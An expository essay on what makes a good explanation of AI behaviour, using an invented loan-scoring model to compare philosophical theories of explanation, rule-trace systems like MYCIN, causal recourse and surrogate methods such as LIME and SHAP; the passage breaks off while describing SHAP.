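# What Counts as a Good Explanation of AI Behaviour

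## The parts of an explanation and the systems to be explained

An explanation of AI behaviour answers a question about why or how an AI system produced a particular result or behaves as it generally does. Lenders and hospitals use such systems to help decide who gets a loan or a treatment, and the people affected often want to know the reasons. So do the engineers who have to repair the systems and the regulators who have to inspect them. The research field that tries to provide these explanations is called explainable AI (XAI) or interpretability. It has many methods but no agreed account of what an explanation is or what makes one good.

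Philosophers of science divide an explanation into the *explanandum*, which is the thing to be explained, and the *explanans*, which is whatever explains it. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, starts from the idea that an explanation answers a "why" question and gives the stock example of a window that shattered because someone threw a rock at it. The shattering is the explanandum, and the throw that caused it is the explanans. Räz allows that statistical and mathematical facts can also explain things. Philosophers have long disputed what makes a fact explanatory.

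### A refused loan

An invented loan decision illustrates the parts of an explanation. A lender's model scores applicants by subtracting twice their debt from their income, both in thousands. It approves anyone who scores at least 10 or has a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the applicant does not). One applicant has an income of 30, debts of 12 and no guarantor. The score is 30 − 2 × 12 = 6, which is below 10, so the model refuses the loan.

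Applicants rarely see a lender's real model. We show the rule here only so that anyone can check a proposed explanation against what the model computes. For large neural networks, we have no such rule to check against, which is partly why people can argue for so long about whether an explanation of one is any good.

"The score was 6, the threshold is 10 and there was no guarantor" is a *local* explanation because it covers one output. The rule is a *global* explanation because it covers the model's behaviour for every possible applicant. Räz points out that anyone who has the global explanation can deduce the local ones. The reverse does not hold, since nobody could work out from a single refusal that the model counts debt twice. A local explanation can be far from complete. Mittelstadt accepts in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that naming one critically influential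 input may be enough to explain one output.

### What "why did it do that?" may be asking

The applicant who asks "why did it do that?" probably means the one output, which the score explains. An auditor who notices that the trained model turns away many people with high incomes might ask the same question about the model. The explanation is that debt counts double. A developer might then ask why debt counts double, which the rule doesn't explain. If the lender fitted the rule to records of old loans, the explanation is in those records and the training process. The problem may instead be in the deployed system, meaning the model together with the office that uses it. Perhaps the applicant had a guarantor and a clerk forgot to enter the name. In that case the model computed what it should have, and the clerk made the mistake.

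Räz proposes to sort explanations by which part of the system the explanandum (what is to be explained) comes from, and which parts the explanans (what explains it) comes from. The parts are the portion of the world the data come from, the dataset, the function from inputs to outputs, the model that computes the function, and the procedure that trained the model. Sorting explanations this way prevents the common mistake of assuming that people affected by a decision don't need to hear about training procedures. They may have no interest in these procedures for their own sake, but the best explanation of their result may draw on them.

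The reason for a model's behaviour can lie outside the model. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) retells the case of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Looking inside the model would confirm that it did this but would not reveal why. Patients with asthma had died less often because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, these patients would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk.

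*What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), makes a coarser distinction between process-based explanations, which cover how an organisation governs its system across design and deployment, and outcome-based explanations, which cover what happened in one decision.

Räz argues that the whole history of an output, including the model, the training process, the data, and how each of these came about, would not be an explanation, because nobody could take it in. An explanation therefore has to leave things out, and much of the disagreement over good explanations is about what can be left out.

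### What the systems compute

A *classifier* takes a description of a case and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "approve" or "refuse". Typically it computes a number for each label and returns the label with the highest number, or it compares a single number with a threshold, as the lender's model does. In *supervised learning*, engineers collect correctly labelled examples instead of writing the classifier's rule by hand. A training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) so that its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The engineers then test the model on examples they kept out of training.

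A *neural network* is one way of computing such a function, using units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its *weights*, adds up the products and a constant, applies a simple fixed function to the sum (a common one replaces negative sums with zero), and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights. A single unit could apply the lender's rule almost exactly: give income a weight of 1, debt a weight of −2 and the guarantor (1 for yes, 0 for no) a weight of 1,000, and approve if the sum is at least 10. The result differs from the rule only for people with a guarantor whose doubled debts exceed their income by more than 990 thousand. These weights are easy to interpret because there are only three and each applies to a named input. A large network has millions or billions of weights, and most of them connect units that have no names.

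A *language model*, the kind of system behind chatbots, is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, until the reply is finished. A reply of 300 tokens therefore takes 300 runs, and a question about "why it said that" may concern one word or the reply's overall direction. Developers first train the network to predict a great deal of existing text and then train it further so that its continuations are useful answers. A commercial chatbot also has parts outside the network that may cause a refusal, such as instructions that the company places before the customer's message and filters on the output.

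### Explanation by printing the rules

Explaining a computer's advice used to be easier. The *expert systems* of the 1970s and 1980s ran on if-then rules that their builders got from specialists. The best known is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections. Its Rule 009 is typical: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strong evidence (0.8 on the program's scale of certainty) that it is *Neisseria*.

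The explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by members of the project, recalls that Edward Shortliffe added a command, RULE, which displayed the code for the rule behind the program's current question. The group realised that an English version would show a doctor why the question mattered. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

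Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a consultation in which the program asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When the user typed WHY, the program printed the rule it was trying to apply: it had already established the organism's stain, shape and need for oxygen, so if the infection did not come from the hospital, there was strong evidence for a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY brought up the next rule, which used the family to identify the organism. The user typed HOW to trace the reasoning in the other direction. Asked how it had established the result of the stain, the program printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

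WHY and HOW both used a record that Scott and colleagues call the history tree, which held each goal the program had pursued, the rules it had tried and whether each had succeeded. WHY moved up the tree and HOW moved down. The program could translate its rules into English automatically because they used a library of only 60 basic expressions, each with a template. The method was crude, but the rules it displayed were the ones the program had run, and later methods have struggled to match that accuracy.

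Rule traces also had limits, which Clancey encountered when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules (*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, 1983). One rule advised against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but no rule contained that reason, so a trace could not show it. Sometimes there was no medical reason to show. The program might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because someone had entered one rule before another. Members of the project also found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user already knew and what had come up before.

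Rule-tracing faded for a different reason, which was that fewer systems were built from rules. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) recounts that large rule bases were hard to scale and took a great deal of human labour to maintain, and that the field moved towards models that learn from data. MYCIN's trace was useful because it was short and every step was already in medical terms. One can still trace a neural network exactly, by recording every multiplication and addition between input and output, but the record would be long and its steps would be arithmetic on numbers that no person chose.

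### Having the weights without the explanation

A neural network can be puzzling even though every part of it is open to inspection. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that people who study those lines understand them. After training, the network consists of millions of weights. A researcher who has them can compute any intermediate value and run any experiment, but still cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

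They argue that understanding has so far needed a compact description, and that some behaviour may not have one. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short list of rules for Go. A network that recognises photographs has learned a lot of detail about what things look like, and there may be no short description of it. Engineers have shrunk image networks to around 100,000 parameters, which is still too many for a person to make sense of.

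The argument is stronger against global explanations than against local ones. A model with no short description may still produce many outputs that have short explanations, and Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may one day find a compact description of a trained network. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, who explain networks by their internal representations and computations, have worked out parts of several networks. They use more than the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) notes that their methods need access to the network's internal states, usually the values its units take when it runs on an input. Researchers do not yet have complete explanations of these networks. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the AI company's page for its interpretability research, stated in late 2025 that "nobody really knows" how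 large language models work internally. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) reported that his team at Google DeepMind had stopped pursuing a complete understanding of a model in favour of narrower work it could test.

### Transparency, post-hoc explanation and a muddle of terms

The standard names for the two broad responses to an opaque model come from Lipton. *Transparency* means a person can understand how the model works. A *post-hoc explanation* comes after training, from a method separate from the model's own computation, and may be useful without revealing how the model works.

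Lipton finds that people use "transparency" to mean several things. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time, as they easily can with the lender's model. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense separately, though this can mislead because a model may link vaccination to a higher or lower risk of flu depending on whether its other inputs include old age or immune deficiency. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for example a proof that it will always settle on one solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses these categories to sort models, and its experiments limit the depth of decision trees so that a person can follow them. The limit is needed because, as Lipton argues, no type of model is inherently transparent, and a very long rule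 list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

Post-hoc explanations include pictures that highlight the influential parts of an image, lists of similar past cases, and sentences written by a second model. They are attractive because they don't require giving up an accurate model, but they can mislead. In the loan case, a letter telling the applicant that people with similar debts often fall behind on their payments might be true and would sound like a reason, but the rule does not refer to other people. Lipton warns that developers who tune such explanations to satisfy their audience may, deliberately or not, produce ones that are plausible but misleading. He adds that human explanations are much the same, since human brains have none of the kinds of transparency and the reasons people give for their decisions may come from a separate process.

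*Interpretability* usually refers to a property of a model, how well a person can understand it, whereas an *explanation* is something one party gives another. The lender's rule is as interpretable as a model can be, but an applicant who is told only that they were refused still has no explanation.

Beyond that, usage is inconsistent. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the risk-management framework of the US standards agency, ties explainability to "how" a system made a decision and interpretability to "why". Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) reverse the two in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*. The meaning of "transparency" also varies. Mittelstadt, who concedes that his definitions may contradict other people's, uses the word for information about how an organisation designs, tests and governs its system. A lender could publish all of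 that and be transparent in his sense, yet keep its rule secret and leave applicants with no way of knowing how the model works.

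## Philosophical theories of explanation applied to a model's decision

Most people would accept the lender's rule and the applicant's figures as an explanation of the refusal, but it is harder to say what makes them one. Philosophers of science have offered several general answers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* traces the modern debate to an account that Carl Hempel developed in the 1940s. Later philosophers mostly started from cases that his account got wrong. Their examples involved shadows, infections and billiard balls, but the same problems arise in explaining loan decisions.

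### Deduction from a law

For Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular conditions. Their *deductive-nomological* account ("nomological" means roughly "lawful") makes four requirements:

- The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans.
- The explanans must contain general laws that the deduction needs.
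- Experiment or observation must be able to test the explanans, at least in principle.
- The sentences in the explanans must be true.

One of Hempel and Oppenheim's examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment before it rises, because the glass heats up and expands first. Both movements follow from the laws of thermal expansion and the facts about this thermometer, so someone who knew those laws and facts could have predicted them. Hempel and Oppenheim thought an explanation was fully adequate only if it could have served as a prediction. "The car overturned because a tyre burst" falls short, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

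The loan refusal fits this pattern well. The lender's rule is the law, and the conditions are the income of 30, the debts of 12 and the lack of a guarantor. The rule and conditions together entail the refusal. As with the burst tyre, "Your debts were too high" does not entail the outcome by itself, since someone with the same debts and an income of 34 would get the loan.

Hempel and Oppenheim require the explanans to be true. They considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support it, but decided against this. If new evidence overturns an explanans, they would say that it was never a correct explanation, however reasonable it was to believe it. If a bank sends out letters of explanation in good faith and an audit then finds that its model does not follow the rule in the letters, on this view the letters never explained the model's decisions.

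It is less clear that the lender's rule is a law. Hempel contrasted the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure with the claim that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald. That claim, if true, is true by accident, and belonging to the board does not explain why any member is bald. The lender's rule is more like a law, because it determines what would happen to people who have not applied yet. But it applies at only one lender, and only until someone changes it.

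The same doubt arises for neural networks. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that networks are explainable, treating a network's configuration as the lawlike premise and its input as the condition. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, doubt that a network is an instance of a law, and add that such deductions have little to do with how people in the field explain models. Even if a network were an instance of a law, a deduction from millions of weights could meet all four requirements without helping anyone understand the decision.

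The best-known counterexample to the account is a flagpole and its shadow. One can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the laws of light, and this deduction explains the length. One can also deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, the same angle and the same laws. This second deduction meets the account's requirements equally well, but the shadow's length does not explain the pole's height.

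The flagpole problem also arises in the loan case. Under the scoring rule, 6 = income − 2 × 12, so the applicant's income must be 30 thousand. The premises are true and the deduction is valid, but the score does not explain why the applicant earns that much, as facts about their job would.

A second kind of counterexample adds an irrelevant premise. John Jones regularly takes birth control pills, no man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and so John Jones does not become pregnant. This argument also meets every requirement but explains nothing. The same problem arises if the loan applicant signed the form in blue ink. The refusal can be deduced from the true generalisation that the lender refuses everyone who signs in blue ink, scores below 10 and has no guarantor, but the ink had nothing to do with it.

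### Statistical relevance and causal processes

In 1971 Wesley Salmon, who devised the example of the pills, proposed that an explanation is a collection of statistically relevant facts, not an argument. Within a population A, a factor C is *statistically relevant* to an outcome B if learning C changes the probability of B, that is, if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). To explain an individual outcome, one states its probability in the whole population and divides the population into groups with different probabilities that no further relevant factor would split. One then gives the probability for each group and says which group the individual belongs to.

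Suppose the lender refuses 40% of its applicants. The probability of refusal is 1 for people who score below 10 and have no guarantor, and 0 for everyone else. Adding that the applicant belongs to the first group completes the explanation. Ink colour is left out because it changes neither probability.

Hempel also allowed for statistical explanations, but only when the explaining facts make the outcome highly probable. Salmon dropped that condition. If a language model gives a word a probability of 2% and the software happens to pick it, the choice is unexplained on Hempel's account, but on Salmon's the probabilities explain it as well as they would have explained a likelier word. The same facts would therefore also have explained the word not being picked. Salmon accepted this, while admitting that many people would find it odd.

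Statistical relevance does not help with the flagpole, because it is symmetric. If income is relevant to the score, the score is relevant to income. It can also fail to distinguish one causal structure from another. Suppose all applicants have the same debts and no guarantor, so that the decision depends only on income, and the lender refuses more people from one district than from others. Jobs in the district might pay badly, so that the district affects income and income affects the decision. Or people on low incomes might move there for the cheap rents, so that income affects both the address and the decision. In both cases, the district makes no difference to the probability of refusal once we know the income, so the statistics can be identical. But moving house could help an applicant only in the first case.

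By 1984 Salmon had given up on a purely statistical account. On his *causal-mechanical* account, we explain an event by tracing the physical processes and interactions that led to it. A causal process can carry a mark from one place to another, as a moving baseball carries a scuff. A shadow cannot, because a change to its shape disappears unless someone keeps making it. This account gets the direction of explanation right, since the process runs from the applicant's income to the score and not back.

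Salmon's account is worse at relevance. Christopher Hitchcock pointed out that a cue passes both momentum and a chalk mark to a billiard ball, and Salmon's account gives no basis for saying that only the momentum explains where the ball goes. If the loan office scans its forms, the colour of the ink travels to the lender's computer along with the figures, so the ink again counts as part of the explanation. Tracing processes also would not reveal that an applicant with an income of 50 and debts of 22 would have had the same score and result, even with a complete record of the electrical signals behind this refusal.

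Salmon conceded the point about relevance in 1997. He suggested that explanations need both statistical relevance and a connecting process, but never worked the idea out in detail. Other philosophers turned to mechanisms, which are organised systems of interacting parts. Their work has become a model for research on how neural networks work internally.

### What would change under an intervention

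On James Woodward's *interventionist* account, from 2003, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values. An intervention is a manipulation of C that can affect E only through C. To explain why E has a certain value, we must derive that value from the actual value of C and a true causal generalisation linking C to E. The generalisation must also let us work out how E would have differed if C had been different. Woodward calls questions about such differences "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

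The account handles both of the awkward loan cases. Cutting the debts from 12 to 10 or raising the income to 34 would bring the score up to 10, which is enough for approval. Changing the ink would have no effect, so the ink is irrelevant. Overwriting the score of 6 in the lender's database with a 12 would not change the applicant's salary, so the score does not explain the income.

Woodward's account of explanation does not require laws either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), a generalisation only has to hold under some range of interventions. Hooke's law, which says that a spring's force is proportional to its extension, fails when the spring is stretched too far, but it still explains the force at smaller extensions. The lender's rule can therefore explain refusals even though the lender may replace it next month.

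One objection is that the account seems to favour the lowest level of detail, because a more detailed description answers more what-if questions. If so, the best explanation of a neural network's output would be the full list of weights and calculations. Woodward replies that coarser facts can make finer ones irrelevant to the outcome. In the loan case, anyone who knows the score and whether there is a guarantor learns nothing more about the decision from the income and debts.

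Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the interventionist account for deep networks. Grimsley focuses on attention weights, numbers inside some networks that seem to show which words the network relied on. Jain and Wallace altered these weights in a network that rated film reviews, so that a word like "was" appeared important instead of a word like "waste", and the rating stayed the same. They concluded that attention weights do not explain the output. Grimsley accepts their conclusion but not their reasoning, and argues that the units of a deep network are so interconnected that nobody could intervene on one without disturbing the others.

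Grimsley's argument seems to treat two difficulties as one. An engineer can overwrite the value of a single unit during a run and let the rest of the calculation proceed. Later units will change as a result, but that is the effect under study, and it does not spoil the intervention. Grimsley is more convincing in saying that no person could take in all the dependencies that such experiments would reveal. That is a reason to look for summaries, but it doesn't show that the dependencies are missing.

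### Fewer patterns, more conclusions

Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher stayed closer to Hempel. On their *unificationist* account, science explains by deriving many different facts from a few assumptions, as Newton did when he derived the motions of falling apples and orbiting planets from the same laws. Friedman's 1974 version had technical faults, and Kitcher's 1989 version became the standard one. Kitcher defined an *argument pattern* as an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them. The best set of patterns yields the most conclusions from the fewest and most restrictive patterns, and a derivation explains if it uses a pattern from that set. Kitcher gave no general formula for weighing these criteria against each other, so no one could yet measure unification.

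"The income is __, the debts are __, the score is therefore __" is a good pattern because it covers every applicant. A version that mentions blue ink covers fewer people and yields no new conclusions, so we don't need it. Kitcher dealt with the flagpole similarly. We already explain the sizes of things by how they came into being and what has happened to them since, and this works even for objects that cast no shadow. Deriving sizes from shadows would add another pattern but no new conclusions. By the same reasoning, we can derive people's incomes from their jobs and hours whether or not they have ever applied for a loan, so we don't need a pattern that derives incomes from credit scores.

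But this depends on how much else we are trying to explain. Eric Barnes observed that Newtonian mechanics lets us derive the planets' past positions from their future ones as economically as the reverse, yet we do not think the future explains the past. A similar problem arises if we look only at the lender's records. They give each applicant's income, debts and score, and we can derive any one of these from the other two with a single equation. Deriving incomes from scores is then as unified as deriving scores from incomes. Kitcher holds that our judgements about causes come from our search for unified theories, but in this case the search does not settle which explains which, and we have to rely on what we already know about causes.

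### An answer to a question

Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980, against earlier theories, that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. The question has three parts: the fact to be explained; a *contrast class*, the alternatives the questioner has in mind; and a *relevance relation*, which fixes what kind of information would count as an answer. For example, someone who asks "Why is this conductor warped?" may be comparing it with another conductor, or with its own earlier, straight shape. They may want to know what caused the warping, or what purpose the shape serves in a power station. A good answer has to be true and favour the fact over its alternatives.

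If the applicant got a loan last year with the same income of 30 but debts of only 5, then "because your debts have gone up to 12" may be all the explanation needed. If the applicant instead asks why a neighbour with the same income and debts got a loan, the debts can't explain the difference, and the answer should mention the neighbour's guarantor. The philosopher Peter Lipton later worked out which causes can answer a contrastive question.

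The other theorists can accept the view up to this point, since they all agree that people's interests determine what they want explained. Van Fraassen went further and held that the flagpole's asymmetry depends on context too. He described a tower whose builder chose its height so that it would cast a shadow of a certain length, and suggested that here the shadow explains the height. Similarly, a self-employed applicant who knows the lender's rule might take on extra work until the income reaches 34, because 34 gives a score of 10. By van Fraassen's reasoning, the score would then explain the income. Kitcher and Salmon replied that in such cases the *desire* for a certain result explains what happened. That seems right, because the applicant wanted a score of 10 before the score existed, and would have done the extra work even if the lender had later lost the form and never produced a score.

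Kitcher and Salmon also objected that van Fraassen places no limits on the relevance relation. Someone could define "astral influence" as a relevance relation and explain the refusal by the position of Saturn. Van Fraassen can reply that accepted science rules this out, but then accepted science, rather than his theory, mostly determines what counts as relevant. The reply also helps little when experts disagree about what explains something, as they often do with neural networks. Räz allows for some dependence on context but thinks that the question limits the answers. If someone asks which small changes to an application would reverse the decision, the answer has to draw on facts about where the model separates approvals from refusals.

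### Where the verdicts differ

All these philosophers agree that a statement can be true and well supported without explaining anything, as with the entries in a field guide to birds. They also agree that an explanation of the refusal should include the income, the debts and the missing guarantor. The table shows how their accounts differ on the two awkward cases.

| Account | Do the score of 6 and the debts of 12 explain the income of 30? | Does blue ink help to explain the refusal? |
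|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Yes | Yes |
| Statistical relevance | Yes | No |
| Causal-mechanical | No | Possibly, since the scan carries the colour |
| Interventionist | No | No |
| Unificationist | No, unless we consider only the lender's records | No |
| Pragmatic (van Fraassen) | Perhaps, if the question is about purposes | Only if the context makes ink relevant |

The interventionist account does best here, though two cases are a weak test. It also differs from the unificationist account in a way that matters more in practice. If ten more lenders adopt the same rule, one pattern covers many more decisions, which counts in the explanation's favour by Kitcher's standard. For Woodward, the explanation of this applicant's refusal is no deeper than before, because the other lenders' decisions add no information about what this refusal depended on.

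### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Someone who asks what caused a loan refusal may want to know either what in the application caused the model to produce that output or what causes people to default on loans, which is the lender's concern. These questions are easy to confuse because both answers may mention debt.

Suppose the lender fitted its rule to old loans and found that people with large debts defaulted more often, but the cause was illness, which led people to borrow and later stopped them from working. It would still be true that the applicant's debt of 12 thousand lowered the score by 24, and that a debt of 10 thousand would have brought approval. But if a relative paid off 2 thousand of the debt, the applicant would get the loan without becoming any less likely to fall ill and default. The explanation covers the model's decision but not the defaults, which further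 work on the model alone could not explain. Similarly, the pneumonia model gave patients with asthma a lower risk, but asthma was not what kept them alive.

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) gives an example in which the gap leads to bad advice. A lender grants a loan if the applicant's income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000. A second model, which learns from past cases to predict the lender's decisions, predicts approval for anyone with a safety deposit box because everyone who had one got a loan. Adding a box to an application would change this model's prediction, but renting one would not change the lender's decision. Savings of 45,001 would, since five times that is 225,005.

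This problem arises in work on *algorithmic recourse*, which advises people how to get a better decision. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) criticised earlier methods for assuming that a statement about how the model would treat different inputs could serve directly as advice, without considering the causal relations among the things people would have to change. In the loan model of *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026), for example, a high income can lead to high expenses, so raising income may also raise expenses.

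*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) distinguishes acceptance (changing the model's prediction) from improvement (changing the condition the model is meant to predict). The aunt's gift achieves only acceptance. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) adds that advice of this kind can damage the model by teaching applicants to game it. It proposes designing the model and the advice together, and reports that advice based on real causes greatly reduces the incentive to game the system and makes predictions more accurate.

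### What explanation methods take for granted

Engineers who invent explanation methods rarely say which theory of explanation they hold, so philosophers have tried to infer it from the methods. Schuster and Boge match several methods to philosophical theories. Research on mechanisms inside networks resembles the causal-mechanical tradition. Methods that show how a different input would have changed the output answer Woodward's what-if questions, and can provide causal information when the change corresponds to an intervention. SHAP, a popular feature-attribution method, does not in general establish causes, though it may help researchers find possible causes to test. Schuster and Boge conclude that different methods suit different questions and that one phenomenon may have several good explanations.

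Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, ask a more basic pair of questions. Do the inventors of a method assume that an explanation exists independently of us? And do they assume that we can know it? The answers give four groups, which cut across the theories of Hempel and his successors:

- *Logical positivist* methods assume that the explanation exists and that we can obtain all of it from the model.
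- *Contemporary realist* methods assume that it exists but that we can know it only from a particular standpoint.
- *Interpretive* methods assume that it exists only in human minds, so that a good one is one that matches human understanding.
- *Postmodern* methods deal only in relations between one input or model and another.

Mattioli and colleagues find that small technical changes can move a method from one group to another. They compare four methods that rely on gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each input changes. The plain gradient is positivist in their scheme. For the lender's score, it is 1 for income and −2 for debt, which are facts about the formula. Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image, counts as realist because its inventors justified it by how well it located objects. Layer-wise relevance propagation splits the output into one term for each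 input. It counts as interpretive because its inventors defended it largely with pictures that looked right. Integrated Gradients counts as postmodern because it explains an input only by comparison with a reference input.

In the loan example, the choice of reference determines whether Integrated Gradients counts the applicant's income for or against them. If the reference is an applicant with no income and no debts, the method attributes +30 to the income and −24 to the debts, which add up to the score of 6. If the reference is an applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 5, whose score is 30, it attributes −10 to the income and −14 to the debts, which add up to −24, the difference between the two applicants' scores.

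But "postmodern" seems too strong, because once someone has chosen the reference, the numbers follow by arithmetic. The reference works like van Fraassen's contrast class, and even his critics could accept that our interests select the contrast. The four labels also depend heavily on how the original papers argued for their methods, and Mattioli and colleagues acknowledge that later work may justify a method on other grounds. They are right to warn against judging every method by one standard, but a bank that uses Integrated Gradients to inform applicants should test whether it informs them correctly, whatever its inventors believed about explanation.

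Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, review what philosophers of medicine expect of an explanation and find that no single account of causation serves all of medicine. Emergency doctors look for a cause that treatment can change now, while doctors in preventive medicine look for more distant causes, such as diet and genes. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson hold that a causal claim in medicine needs evidence of both a statistical dependence and a mechanism, which is close to Salmon's final position. Others doubt that doctors need causal explanations from AI. Alex London argues that medicine often succeeds with well-tested associations, and that accuracy should come first.

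Mattioli and Pelillo recommend choosing the method by the task. Feature attribution may be enough to communicate a risk, but justifying an intervention requires a counterfactual or mechanistic explanation. This advice is safe only if the explanation is about the patient and not just the model. A counterfactual explanation of the pneumonia model could correctly state that a patient's predicted risk would have been lower if they had had asthma, but no doctor should act on that.

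## Simplified models offered as explanations

Many explanations of a model's decisions describe a simpler model fitted to imitate the original, which researchers call a *surrogate model*. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) argued that most research on explainable AI was producing such simplified models, and that these can mislead people who are given them as explanations.

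### The argument against approximations

Their argument runs as follows:

1. Most methods for explaining AI produce an approximation of the model that made the decision.
2. Approximations work like scientific models, which are reliable for some range of cases (their *domain*) and unreliable outside it.
3. To rely on an approximation safely, a person has to know its domain, and the people affected by a decision usually don't.
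4. An approximation can therefore mislead them when someone offers it as an explanation.

In 2019 the common approximations were linear models, which give each input a weight, and decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no tests. Researchers have since studied the internal mechanisms of networks more, but *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) still described feature attribution as the most influential approach.

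The comparison with science relies on cases like Newtonian physics. Newton's laws are good enough for most engineering, but satellite navigation needs corrections from general relativity to be accurate. Engineers can use the laws safely because they know roughly where the laws fail.

Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Mary Hesse. A scientific model's *positive analogies* are the properties we know it shares with the thing it represents, its *negative analogies* are those we know it does not share, and its *neutral analogies* are those we don't yet know whether it shares.

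Suppose the lender tells our applicant, "We approve people with an income of at least 34." This surrogate matches the real rule for anyone with debts of 12 and no guarantor. It correctly shows that a higher income helps (a positive analogy) but leaves out debt (a negative analogy). An auditor who has the real rule can tell the two apart, but the applicant can't, so for them all of it is neutral, including the figure of 34. If they get a raise to 36 and borrow another 3 thousand, they will expect a loan, but their score will still be 36 − 2 × 15 = 6.

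The example also shows the three-way trade-off that Mittelstadt and colleagues describe between an approximation's simplicity, the size of its domain and its accuracy there. The income rule is simple and accurate but covers few people. If the lender applies it to everyone, it stays simple but becomes inaccurate. Adding debt and guarantors makes it accurate for everyone but turns it into the lender's full rule, and the equivalent for a neural network would be too long to read.

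Linear approximations also can't represent effects that depend on the size of a change or on other variables. Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate both problems with an example from Tim Miller's review of research on explanation. You think a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If you then hear that it has three wings, you will probably assume it is a bee that lost one, but if you hear that it has two, you may decide it is a fly. You would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings, so the effect of the legs depends on the wings. A linear model can't represent either pattern because it gives legs and wings one fixed weight each. The loan decision shows both patterns. Raising the applicant's income from 30 to 33 changes nothing, raising it to 34 reverses the decision, and the income they need depends on their debts.

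Mittelstadt and colleagues call approximations a "do it yourself kit" for explanations, which an expert who knows their limits can use to answer what-if questions. They do not rule out that a false model can explain something, but they object that the field rarely tests its approximations or works out where they hold. They want anyone who gives an approximation to an affected person to state its domain and limits, and they favour contrastive explanations, which need no approximation.

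### How LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT assign weights

Three methods were at the centre of this dispute. The best known is LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which fits a small linear model around one input:

1. Describe the input by features that can be on or off, such as whether a word is present in a text or a patch is visible in an image.
2. Make many altered copies of the input by switching off features at random.
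3. Run the original model on every copy and record its outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance *D* from the original input. The formula is exp(−*D*²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear model with a limited number of features to these outputs, making the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In one example, a classifier sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. LIME showed that the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. An engineer who sees this knows that the accuracy figure is misleading and knows what to fix.

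Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a list of visible and hidden patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". They also acknowledged that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies of the input and showing users the result. They thought LIME was fairly robust to the randomness of its sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations that users should not ignore.

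*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. The method starts from a base value, the model's average output when none of the input's features are known. It then fills in the actual features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. Because the result can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. These averages are *Shapley values*, which game theorists devised to divide the proceeds of joint work.

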